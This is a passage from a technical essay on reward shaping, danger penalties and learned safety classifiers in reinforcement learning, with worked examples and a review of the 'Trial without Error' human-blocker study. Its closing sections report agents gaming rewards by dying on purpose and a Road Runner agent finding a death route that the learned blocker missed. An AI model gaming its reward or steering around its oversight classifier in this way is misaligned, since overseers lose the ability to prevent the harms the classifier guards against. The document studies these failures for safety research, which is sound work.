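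The converse therefore implies that the extra reward does harm in some environment, but not necessarily in the designer's own. Suppose the toy car receives a bonus of 1 for holding speed 8. No potential produces that bonus, but it is harmless because holding speed 8 was already best. The same bonus for holding speed 7 makes holding that speed worth 80 and speeding up worth 79, so the car settles at the wrong speed. The designer can't tell which bonus is safe without already knowing the best speed.

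Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the modern general treatment. They sort reward functions into groups that lead to the same result, such as the same set of optimal policies, and characterise every change of reward that stays within a group. For optimal policies, the Bellman equation indicates what such a change must satisfy. A new reward r̃ has the same optimal policies as the old one if there is some function V of states for which

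E[ r̃ + γV(s′) ] = V(s) for every action that was optimal in s

E[ r̃ + γV(s′) ] < V(s) for every other action

Potential-based shaping always meets this condition, with V equal to the old optimal value minus Φ. The bonus at speed 8 meets it too. But checking the condition for an arbitrary reward requires knowing which actions were optimal, which is what training was meant to find out. Potential-based shaping is useful because the designer can skip the check.

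### The same thing as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for agents that keep their Q-values in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the starting values. He compares a Q-learning agent that starts with the table Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards with one that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives none. If both have the same experiences, each update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

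The proof is by induction. Before any updates, both tables have changed by zero. Now suppose that after some number of updates each entry has changed by the same amount Δ(s, a) in both tables. The next transition gives the first agent the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and the second agent the error

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

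Taking Φ(s′) out of the maximum turns the second line into the first. Both agents multiply the same error by the same learning rate, so their tables change equally again. For example, when the toy car first speeds up from 7 to 8, an agent with shaping and an empty table has an error of 7 + 2 = 9. An agent without shaping whose table starts at ten times the speed has an error of 7 + 0.9 × 80 − 70 = 9.

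The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most agents choose actions by comparing values within a state, so the two agents behave identically. For the match to hold on the last step of a run, Φ must be zero at the end, as in Grześ's rule.

Potential-based shaping thus gives a table-based agent a first guess, which experience then corrects, but that guess can still matter a great deal. Wiewiora points out that when the agent must find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic values keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this dependence on starting values, showing that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective without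 changing which states it favours. Adding c changes every shaping reward before the end of a run by −(1 − γ)c, so with γ = 0.9, lowering all potentials by 100 adds 10 to each of these rewards.

Neural networks complicate the equivalence between shaping rewards and starting values. Designers can't easily set a network's starting outputs to match a chosen function, and training may overwrite them. The agent receives shaping rewards on every transition, so their effect should last longer than that of starting values.

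### Bonuses that the agent has to repay

Many agents receive an intrinsic bonus, a reward that comes from the learning process instead of the environment. Most of these bonuses encourage exploration. Random Network Distillation (RND), for example, trains one network to predict the outputs of a second, fixed network with random weights, and rewards the agent for visiting states where the prediction is poor, which tend to be unfamiliar. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck in front of a screen of flashing random images, because the images never become predictable.

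These bonuses change during training and depend on the agent's history, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them. Devlin and Kudenko took a step towards covering them in 2012 by proving that the potential can change over time without changing the best policy. The shaping terms still cancel if we subtract the same potential when the agent leaves a state as we added when it arrived.

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found a way to convert almost any bonus into one that leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent receives the bonus as usual until the last step of the run, when all the earlier bonuses, adjusted for discounting, are subtracted from its reward. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 on the first two steps of a three-step run, the amount subtracted is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 = 2.35. Discounted to the start, that is worth 1.9, the same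 as the two bonuses together. The method requires only that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions.

A large deduction at the end of a run can mislead a learner for a while by making states near the end look bad. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which keeps the final deduction near zero on average. This made a decisive difference in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The results below are from the setting where the bonus distorted the best policy most often.

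| Reward | Training steps until the agent settled | Steps per run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised, repaid bonus | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid bonus without normalising | never | 634.7 |
| No bonus | never | 634.8 |

In the easiest setting, the ordinary bonus was slightly faster than the normalised one, taking 1.46 million steps rather than 1.67 million. Forbes and colleagues suggest that an agent in a simple environment can learn too early that the bonus is worthless in the end, and stop following it before solving the task. They also tested a 50-square path along a cliff edge. The repaid bonus worked better than no bonus, but no agent learned a stable policy and most runs still ended with the agent falling off the cliff.

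*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* generalised the method later in 2024. Its Generalized Reward Matching can cancel each bonus earlier, for example after a fixed delay, as long as it cancels each one exactly once. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both cancellation methods in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores without an exploration bonus. Neither did better than plain RND, and neither did a third method that phases out the bonus during training.

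Their replacement, ADOPS, lets the agent keep part of the bonus. It estimates the value of each action separately for the base reward and for the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best. If an action earns 3 points less base return than the best one, the bonus may make up almost 3 of those points but no more. If an action is already the best, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary so that it stays the best. This allows rewards that no potential could produce, and Forbes and colleagues report that it outperformed plain RND in Montezuma's Revenge. The drawback, as the converse predicts, is that the ideal rule needs the true values of actions under the base reward, while a working agent has only estimates, which may be poor early in training.

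*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes potentials learned with the help of a model that interprets images, and relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep revising them during training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) examines rewards that a language model writes freely, and does not claim that they preserve the best policy. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone cannot be collected repeatedly, but it can still make a worse route more attractive. A bonus given at every step may encourage the agent to delay finishing.

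Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods that revise their extra rewards during training and finds that theory offers limited guidance on how these changes interact with neural networks and replay buffers. The proofs establish which policy is best under the shaped reward but don't guarantee that an agent will find it.

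## Why a danger penalty changes the objective, and how large it must be

Lipton and colleagues call intrinsic fear "a learned reward shaping" in their abstract, but write in their analysis that it "perturbs the objective function". These descriptions conflict if shaping means the potential-based kind, which leaves the best policy unchanged. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) also lists intrinsic fear under reward shaping, but adds that it sacrifices some optimality.

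To the learner, the danger penalty resembles shaping because it gives frequent, early feedback. A punishment for failure comes once, at the end of a run, whereas −λF(s′) applies on every step into a state like those that preceded past failures. But potential-based shaping subtracts reward when the agent enters a low-potential state and adds it back when the agent leaves, while the danger penalty adds nothing back.

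### An edge that pays double

Suppose an agent stands in a safe place that pays 1 a step. Nearby is an edge that pays 2 a step, but on each step there the agent has a 5 per cent chance of falling, which ends the run. Moving to the edge takes one step, which pays 1. With γ = 0.95, staying in the safe place for ever is worth 1/0.05 = 20. The value E of standing at the edge satisfies

E = 2 + 0.95 × 0.95 × E

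where one 0.95 is the chance of surviving the step and the other is the discount. So E = 2/0.0975 = 20.51, and going to the edge is worth 1 + 0.95 × 20.51 = 20.49. Under the base reward, the agent should go, although it will fall after 20 steps on average.

Now subtract λ from the reward for every step that ends at the edge or in the fall. E becomes (2 − λ)/0.0975, and going to the edge is worth

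1 − λ + 0.95(2 − λ)/0.0975 = 20.49 − 10.74λ

This drops below 20 once λ exceeds about 0.045, so a penalty of less than a twentieth of the safe place's reward is enough to change the best policy.

The potential-based version assigns a potential of −λ to the edge and zero to every other state, including the fall. The agent loses 0.95λ when it moves to the edge. It then receives 0.95 × (−λ) + λ = 0.05λ for each further step it survives there, and λ if it falls. These rewards average 0.0975λ per step, which raises E by exactly λ. Going to the edge is then worth 1 − 0.95λ + 0.95(20.51 + λ) = 20.49, whatever the value of λ.

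We can separate the part of the danger penalty that acts like shaping from the part that doesn't. Let Φ = −(λ/γ)F, with Φ = 0 at the end of a run. For any step that does not end the run,

−λF(s′) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (λ/γ)F(s)

The bracket is potential-based, so it can't change the best policy. The last term penalises every step that begins in danger. If the step ends in a catastrophe, a further penalty of λ is left over. In the edge example, about 95 per cent of the return the agent loses to the penalty comes from steps that begin in danger and only 5 per cent from falling, so the penalty mostly discourages standing near the edge. A designer who only wanted to discourage falling could subtract a penalty for the fall alone, which would have to exceed 1 to keep the agent in the safe place.

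The penalty can also make the agent seek the catastrophe. Suppose the agent is already at the edge and has no way back, and λ is 40, as in Adventure Seeker. Staying there gives a return of (2 − 40)/0.0975 ≈ −390, while stepping off at once gives −40, so the best policy is to step off. Sanchez and colleagues' earlier agent may have died early for the same reason. Intrinsic fear subtracts λ for a catastrophe and up to λ for each step near one, so the total penalty for a long stay in danger can exceed the penalty for the catastrophe. A designer can rule this out by setting the catastrophe penalty to at least λ/(1 − γ), the discounted penalty for staying in danger for ever, which is 800 here.

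### A wrong reward or a forgotten one

Whether the best policy should change depends on why the agent keeps failing. In the edge example, the base reward includes no penalty for a fall beyond the loss of future reward. If a fall is catastrophic, that base reward is wrong, and an agent that learned the best policy for it would still go to the edge. To keep the agent away, the designer has to change the objective. Potential-based shaping cannot do this because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

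Suppose instead that the base reward includes −10 for a fall. Going to the edge is then worth only 15.62, so the agent should stay where it is. If an agent with a neural network keeps going back to the edge anyway, the likely cause is forgetting, as with the toy car. Potential-based shaping looks like a suitable reminder, because it penalises the agent when it reaches the edge, usually before a fall, and can't make excessive caution the best policy.

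However, shaping may stop deterring the agent if the replay buffer loses every fall. In the remaining data, the edge gives a reward of 2 per step forever, so going there appears to be worth 1 + 0.95 × 40 = 39. Shaping preserves the best policy for the world these data describe, which is to go to the edge. An agent that learns fully from the data also learns the later shaping rewards that offset the initial deduction, so its estimate returns to 39. At best, shaping delays the relapse. A danger penalty lowers the estimate to 39 − 20λ, so any λ above 0.95 keeps the agent in the safe place for as long as the classifier recognises the edge. The penalty keeps working because no later reward offsets it, which is also why it distorts the objective.

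This argument assumes the agent learns everything in its data. A real network might keep a useful warning for much longer. Lipton and colleagues did not compare intrinsic fear with a DQN that used the same classifier as a potential, which would have separated the benefit of early feedback from the effect of a changed objective.

### How much reward the penalty can cost

Lipton and colleagues object that other methods of altering the reward change the objective everywhere. Their own penalty is meant to change it only near danger, and their first theorem limits how much return the agent can lose as a result.

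Let η(π) be a policy's discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns it into an average reward per step. Base rewards lie between 0 and 1, so η does too. Let π* be the best policy under the base reward, and let ε be the share of its steps that it spends in danger, with later steps counting for less. Let π̃ be the best policy with the penalty. Then

η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The left-hand inequality holds because π* is optimal under the base reward. The proof of the right-hand inequality uses η_F, the average reward with the penalty included.

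1. π* pays at most λ on a share ε of its steps, so η_F(π*) ≥ η(π*) − λε.
2. π̃ is the best policy with the penalty, so η_F(π̃) ≥ η_F(π*).
3. The penalty never adds reward, so η(π̃) ≥ η_F(π̃).

Reading the three lines from the bottom up gives the result. If the best policy never enters danger, ε is zero and the penalty causes no loss of return, however large λ is.

The proof assumes that the classifier gives safe states a score of exactly zero. The same proof works for an imperfect classifier with the average score along the path of π* in place of ε. At λ = 40, an average score of only 0.01 would allow a loss of 0.4, which is 40 per cent of the most any agent could earn.

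Even with a perfect classifier, the guarantee becomes vacuous at small values of ε. At λ = 40, this happens once ε reaches 2.5 per cent of steps, because λε is then 1 and η can't be below zero anyway. It can also happen with the much smaller fear factor of 0.5 used in the Atari games, because some games give rewards rarely. If the best policy scores one point every 100 steps, η(π*) is 0.01, and the guarantee is vacuous once ε reaches 2 per cent.

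The agent may lose little reward even when the theorem's guarantee is empty. The reward in Adventure Seeker equals the player's position on the hill, so standing 0.1 further from the top reduces the reward by 0.1 a step, whether λ is 4 or 4,000. In the edge example, an agent that avoids the edge loses an average of 0.024 a step, although the theorem's bound on the loss at λ = 40 is more than 21. The actual loss depends on how good the best safe alternative is.

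### When the only road is dangerous

Some tasks can't be done without passing near danger. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot, where it gets no reward. Once it reaches a town, it gets a reward of 1 per step for ever, but the only road there runs along a cliff for ten steps. The robot will never drive off the cliff. With γ = 0.95, the trip is worth 0.95¹⁰ × 20 = 11.97 before penalties. If the danger classifier gives the whole road a score of 1, the ten penalties total 8.03λ after discounting. If λ exceeds 1.49, the robot's best policy is to stay at the depot for ever.

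In this case ε is 0.40, so at λ = 1.49 the theorem's bound on the loss is 0.60 a step. The robot loses exactly that much, which is everything it could have earned, so the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions.

Lipton and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that the best policy rarely enters danger. The designer therefore has to know before training that this assumption holds, and the algorithm can't check it.

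One of the paper's closing examples seems to break the assumption. A robot barber gets more reward for a closer shave, which encourages closer contact at a steeper angle, with a catastrophe just beyond the optimal shave. A barber that shaves well is moments away from cutting the customer for nearly the whole job. If every such moment counts as danger, ε is close to 1, and the surest way to avoid the penalty is not to shave the customer at all.

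A classifier that measured likely danger accurately would avoid much of this problem. If F(s) were the true probability of a catastrophe within k steps under the agent's current policy, the robot on the cliff road would receive no penalty. Over a long run, each catastrophe falls within k steps of k different states, so the scores would add up, on average, to k times the number of catastrophes. Without discounting, the danger penalty would therefore add kλ per catastrophe to the λ applied when it happens. With Adventure Seeker's settings of k = 5 and λ = 40, the total is 240. This would change the objective only by increasing the penalty for catastrophes. But training on half-and-half batches makes the classifier overestimate low risks, and old labels date from when the agent was less skilled, so intrinsic fear also penalises many steps that do not lead to a catastrophe.

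### Rare accidents and enormous penalties

A designer could penalise only the accident instead of the states near it. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) calculated how large that penalty must be for a car learning to overtake. A run without an accident earns between −1 and 1, and an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected reward by about pr. With r = 1,000 and p = one in a million, that is only 0.001, so a reckless driver who completes slightly more overtakes gets a higher expected reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that r must be much larger than 1/p, so holding accidents to one in a billion runs requires a penalty far greater than a billion.

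Their rule covers the worst case, in which a tiny risk brings a large gain. If reckless driving gains just 0.001 per run, r only has to exceed 0.001/p, which is still a million when p is one in a billion.

Penalties of this size make the reward extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that its variance is at least

(p − p²)r² − 2p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)²

which is close to pr² when r is much larger than 1/p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, the variance is about 10¹¹, whereas without accidents it could be at most 1. The agent would have to average about 100 billion runs to estimate its expected reward with a standard error of 1 point. It would need a billion runs, on average, to see a single accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore took safety out of the learned part of the system and gave it to a planner with fixed constraints.

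A danger penalty reduces the noise. If one near miss in 10,000 turns into an accident, a fine of 10⁶ for each near miss costs a driver as much on average as a fine of 10¹⁰ for each accident. Near misses happen in one run in 100,000, so the variance is about 10⁻⁵ × 10¹² = 10⁷, which is 10,000 times smaller than with the accident fine. But someone has to know which situations lead to accidents. A classifier trained only on this agent's own accidents would get its first example after a billion runs on average.

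### A penalty that is large enough

If the agent is able to avoid failure completely, some finite penalty will always make it do so. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) has a short proof. Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and let an unsafe state trap the agent and charge it P a step for ever. Suppose that after a fatal mistake the agent reaches an unsafe state within H steps, whatever it does. At best, it earns r_max for H steps and then pays P for ever. An agent that avoids the mistake earns at least r_min for ever. Multiplying both returns by 1 − γ, we find that the mistake is never worthwhile if

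(1 − γᴴ)r_max − γᴴP < r_min

Solving for P gives

P > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With γ = 0.95, paying P for ever costs the same as a single penalty of 20P. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these single penalties are sufficient:

| Steps from mistake to failure | Sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13 |
| 100 | 3,400 |
| 200 | 570,000 |

The penalty has to grow this fast because the agent discounts it. For the aircraft that has flown out of range of the last runway, with 10,800 seconds of fuel left, the penalty would have more than 240 digits.

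*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for deterministic environments with a single penalty at the moment of failure. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe wherever safety is possible, and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further doesn't change this, because a safe policy never incurs it. The theorem does not apply to a danger penalty, because an agent incurs that penalty even if it later recovers.

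Massiani and colleagues offer some support for penalising states before the failure itself. If one doomed state leads to another, they recommend penalising the earlier one, because the agent discounts that penalty less. A classifier that flagged only states where failure is unavoidable could therefore allow a much smaller penalty without penalising any policy that stays safe. The warning might still come too late to help the agent learn, as it did in the bad Cart-Pole runs. Penalising recoverable states warns the agent earlier, but it can also change which safe policy is best.

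The size of the penalty also depends on the base reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite with a thruster, which fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for reaching a fixed point at the target distance, any positive penalty was enough. When they gave it 1 point for being near the right distance, regardless of speed, it needed a penalty of 111, because it could still collect points after failure had become unavoidable. A reward that subtracted points for high speed and thruster use required a penalty of at least 136. A designer who adds reward terms to speed up learning, without making them potential-based, may therefore need a much larger penalty to keep the agent safe.

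These proofs assume that the agent learns exact values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for an agent with a neural network. They also expect penalties to harm performance in environments where any policy can fail by chance.

### When chance can defeat any policy

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for chance by asking for less. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. Their runs have no discounting, and every unsafe state ends the run. They propose what they call the Minmax penalty, which in most cases is

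(R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest average time any policy takes to finish a run. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the risk. Each pair of policies has a starting state where their risks differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

An agent that switches to a safer policy gives up at most about (R_max − R_min) × D in other rewards and lowers its risk by at least C. The switch therefore increases its total expected reward if the penalty exceeds (R_max − R_min) × D / C. With runs of up to 100 steps (D = 100), rewards between 0 and 1, and policies whose risks differ by as little as 1 per cent (C = 0.01), the penalty must exceed about 10,000. Dividing by C has the same effect as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' 1/p, in that a smaller difference in risk requires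 a larger penalty.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the other rewards. A small change to their example shows that this is wrong. An agent can reach a trap in one step or a goal in two, and each step except the one into the trap gives a reward of −1. Transitions are deterministic, so D is 2 and C is 1, and the formula gives a penalty of 2. That is correct, since the agent prefers the trap unless its penalty exceeds 2. If the step into the goal instead gives a reward of 10, the route to the goal earns 9 in total. The agent then takes that route even if the trap's penalty is only 1, but the formula gives 22. The Minmax penalty is sufficient, but it may be much larger than a particular task requires.

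Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested a range of penalties in a grid world with lava, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Large penalties slowed learning, and small ones left the agent unsafe. Calculating D and C exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves, so their algorithm instead bases the penalty on the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far.

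Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this estimate on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. Touching one ended the run. Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO), a standard learning algorithm, failed far less often with the estimated penalty than without it. It also failed less often than Constrained Policy Optimization and a version of TRPO with an adjustable penalty, although both had a cost limit of zero. But the robot with the estimated penalty earned less reward, and the researchers describe their method's policies as very risk-averse.

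### The fear factor as a price

Where failure is sometimes unavoidable, a designer may prefer to set a limit on expected failures and ask for the most reward within it. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The usual way to solve one is to turn the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and maximise

return − λ × (expected failures − limit)

The algorithm raises λ while the agent exceeds the failure limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. For any fixed λ, the limit only adds a constant to the objective, so the agent faces an ordinary penalty of λ per failure. The designer has to decide how many failures are acceptable instead of guessing the size of the penalty.

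A fixed penalty may be unable to produce the chosen number of failures. In the edge example, a penalty of exactly 1 for falling makes the edge and the safe place equally good. At any lower penalty, the agent goes to the edge, and its expected number of falls, discounted like the rewards, is 0.49. At any higher penalty, it stays put and never falls. If the limit is 0.1, an agent that chooses once between the two places would have to go to the edge with a probability of about 0.2 to reach it. That policy is optimal at a penalty of 1, but so is going to the edge every time. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with an example that has one safe state and one failure state, and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. In a deterministic environment with a limit of zero, however, any sufficiently large penalty works.

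In intrinsic fear, the fear factor λ penalises the agent in proportion to the danger score instead of the number of failures. The penalty can lower the average score, but it reduces failures only if the two are closely related. Lipton and colleagues also keep λ constant after the phase-in, while the scores drift upwards as catastrophes become rarer. At λ = 40, the penalty for entering a state with a true risk of 1 per cent could rise from 20 to nearly 40, even though the state had become no more dangerous.

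## What an accuracy guarantee covers when the agent's behaviour changes

The calculations so far mostly use a danger classifier that makes no mistakes. A real one learns from a limited number of states and gets some of them wrong. In their second theorem, Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much those mistakes can reduce the agent's performance, and the limit shrinks as the classifier learns from more states. But it holds only if the training states resemble those the agent later visits, and the states an agent visits keep changing while it learns.

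### What the second theorem promises

The theorem compares an agent trained with a perfect classifier F, which scores every danger state 1 and every other state 0, with an agent trained with a learned classifier F̂, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on N labelled states. The comparison uses each agent's return after subtracting λ for every true danger state it enters. Let L be the average amount per step by which the agent with the learned classifier falls short. If both agents plan with the true discount factor, then with probability at least 1 − δ

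L = O( λ (VC + log(1/δ)) / N )

where O(…) means "at most some constant times". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. The rule "dangerous at speed x or above" has a VC dimension of 1. Moving x can give any single speed either label, but no choice of x makes a slower speed dangerous and a faster one safe. Neural networks can produce far more patterns, and their VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights.

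The full version of the theorem allows the agent to plan with a smaller discount factor than the true one, which makes it less sensitive to the classifier's errors but also short-sighted. With a true factor of 0.99 and a planning factor of 0.9, the term above shrinks tenfold, but the theorem adds 0.9 for the short-sightedness, on a scale where no agent can earn more than 1 per step.

The proof starts from a result in learning theory that limits e, the share of the agent's visits on which the classifier is wrong:

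e ≤ 3200 (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

Each wrong score changes the penalty by λ, so replacing one classifier with the other changes a fixed policy's return by at most λe per step. The lost return is at most twice that, 2λe per step, because the comparison involves two policies.

For a classifier with a VC dimension of 1,000, which is modest for a neural network, the formula requires about 320 million labelled states to bring e down to 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With Adventure Seeker's fear factor of 40, the agent could still lose 0.8 a step at that error rate, in a task where the base reward never exceeds 1. Limiting the loss to 0.01 a step would take about 26 billion labelled states.

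Much of this comes from a large constant in the formula. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015), which Lipton and colleagues cite for the formula, also gives an older bound with a much smaller constant, under which about 2.8 million states are enough. Hanneke quotes a lower bound too, which implies that any method needs at least about 3,100 states in the worst case at 99 per cent confidence.

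There is also a technical slip in the theorem, which uses a rate for a single classifier that Hanneke proved only for a majority vote among many. That rate removes a logarithmic factor from the older bound. According to Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, a single classifier chosen only for its fit to the data cannot always reach the best rate. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, have since proved that a majority vote among three classifiers is enough, with each trained on a different third of the states. The theorem therefore needs a small repair, either restoring the logarithmic factor or adding two classifiers.

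### What an average error leaves out

An error of 1 per cent is an average over all visits, and the mistakes can cluster in particular states. Suppose that, in Cart-Pole, the states that lead to the cart leaving the screen on the left make up 0.5 per cent of visits. A classifier could label all of them safe, giving the agent no warning of that failure, and still be right on 99.5 per cent of visits, which is within the guarantee.

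The theorem limits lost return, not the number of catastrophes. Entering a danger state lowers the return by λ whether or not a catastrophe follows. At λ = 40, a loss of 0.01 per step corresponds to entering one extra danger state every 4,000 steps, or 250 per million steps. The limit is the same whether none or all of those visits end in a catastrophe.

The learning-theory result assumes that the family of classifiers contains one that labels every state correctly. The toy car violates this assumption because speed 8 ends up in both the danger buffer and the safe buffer, so no classifier can match all the labels. The result also assumes that the training states are independent draws. Twenty successive frames of a falling pole are nearly identical, so N overstates how much distinct data the classifier has learned from.

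Finally, the training states must come from the same distribution as the states on which the agent will use the classifier. Batches made up of half danger states and half safe states violate this assumption too, but they do little harm to the classifier's yes-or-no answers. If 1 per cent of visits are to danger states, the batches contain danger states 50 times too often and safe states about half as often as they should. An error rate of 1 per cent on the batches means an error rate of at most 2 per cent on the visits, and missed danger states are 50 times rarer among the visits than in the batches.

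The harder problem is that the theorem needs states visited by an agent trained with F̂, and nobody can collect those before F̂ exists.

Even accuracy on those visits would not be enough. Suppose the cliff road in the previous section is safe, but the classifier gives it a score of 1. If λ exceeds 1.49, the delivery robot stays at the depot for ever. The classifier is right about the depot, so e is zero on the robot's own visits, and the theorem implies that the robot loses nothing, when it actually loses everything it could have earned. The proof also has to follow the agent with the perfect classifier, which would take the road, but it measures errors only on the robot's visits. The guarantee requires a classifier that is accurate on both agents' visits.

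### How much worse the classifier can get

In practice, the agent retrains its classifier as it goes along. Lipton and colleagues treat this case in an appendix. Let ωₜ(s) be the share of the agent's visits that go to state s while it uses classifier number t. The next classifier learns from those visits, but it also changes the agent's behaviour, so the agent ends up using it on the different visits ωₜ₊₁. The appendix therefore adds to the limit on L a term proportional to

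λ ∫ |ωₜ₊₁(s) − ωₜ(s)| ds

The integral is 0 if the agent's visits stay the same and 2 if it visits none of the same states. If 5 per cent of visits move elsewhere, the integral is 0.1. With λ = 40, the product of λ and the integral is 4, four times the most any agent could earn.

Small changes in a classifier can cause large changes in the agent's behaviour. In the edge example, with λ = 0.05, the agent goes to the edge if the classifier gives the edge a score of 0.8 and stays in the safe place if the score is 1. A slight revision of the classifier near the score at which the agent switches moves nearly all of its visits. The visits may therefore not settle down even if successive classifiers differ less and less, although Lipton and colleagues expect both to happen.

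A simpler argument uses ratios. Let m(s) be 1 if s is a danger state that the classifier calls safe, and 0 otherwise. If a new policy visits no state more than C times as often as the old one did, then

Σ ω_new(s) m(s) ≤ C Σ ω_old(s) m(s)

so misses grow at most C-fold. If the classifier missed a danger state on one visit in 1,000 under the old policy and C is 20, it will do so on at most 20 visits in 1,000 under the new one.

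C, the largest factor by which any state becomes more likely under the new policy, can be large even when the policy hardly changes. Suppose no action becomes more than 1.1 times as likely as before. A state 50 steps into a run can then become up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. If the new policy reaches a state the old one never visited, no finite C covers it. The classifier may label that state correctly because it resembles others, but its accuracy on past visits doesn't guarantee this.

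Misses may well grow by close to the full factor of C, because the change in policy depends on the classifier's errors. The agent receives a penalty of λ in a rewarding danger state only if the classifier detects the danger. Training therefore tends to move the agent towards rewarding danger states that the classifier misses.

### Four and a half hours of human blocking

In *Trial without Error*, William Saunders and three colleagues tested how well a learned classifier performs while the agent it oversees keeps learning. The classifier, called a blocker, replaced any action it classified as catastrophic with a safe one and penalised the agent.

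For the first 4.5 hours, a human did this job, watching every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. The researchers then trained an image classifier to imitate the human's decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting false alarms to avoid misses, and used it to oversee the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers defined certain events as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the player must not lose a life on the first level. They chose only events that the right action can still prevent at the last moment. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

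In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker was equally reliable with agents it had not trained on, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. That agent behaved very differently, but a paddle near the bottom of the screen looks much the same whichever agent moved it there. The blocker needed only 120 labelled catastrophes to learn to recognise that position.

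In another experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the human blocked catastrophes in the first phase as before, but afterwards nothing blocked them and the agent received a negative reward for each one. In Pong and Road Runner, this penalty exceeded the most an agent could earn in a run, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to 1 or −1, which made such a large penalty impossible. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

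To find out why, the researchers counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. The agent normally picks actions at random with learned probabilities, so they also tested a version that always took the most probable action. They then repeated both tests with learning switched off. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
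|---|---|---|
| At random, with learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choices while the agent was still learning made attempts at catastrophic actions more frequent, which suggests that random choices weren't the main cause. Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both versions, which suggests that forgetting was involved. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

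The Pong blocker caught every attempt at a catastrophic action, so the agent kept making these attempts because it had forgotten to avoid them. A classifier can penalise an agent for entering a dangerous state only when the agent enters it. In this study, the penalty came with the catastrophic action itself, so an agent that had forgotten the danger had to attempt the action again before the penalty could correct it. Intrinsic fear applies its penalty several steps earlier, which gives such an agent a chance to change course before it reaches the catastrophe.

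### A new way of dying

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more than on the harder second level, so agents often learn to die on purpose. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for most of the training. But after 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

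The blocker had presumably learned from few or no frames of a bird in that corner, so its earlier accuracy did not guarantee accuracy there. The agent kept visiting the corner because dying there increased its reward and the blocker did not intervene.

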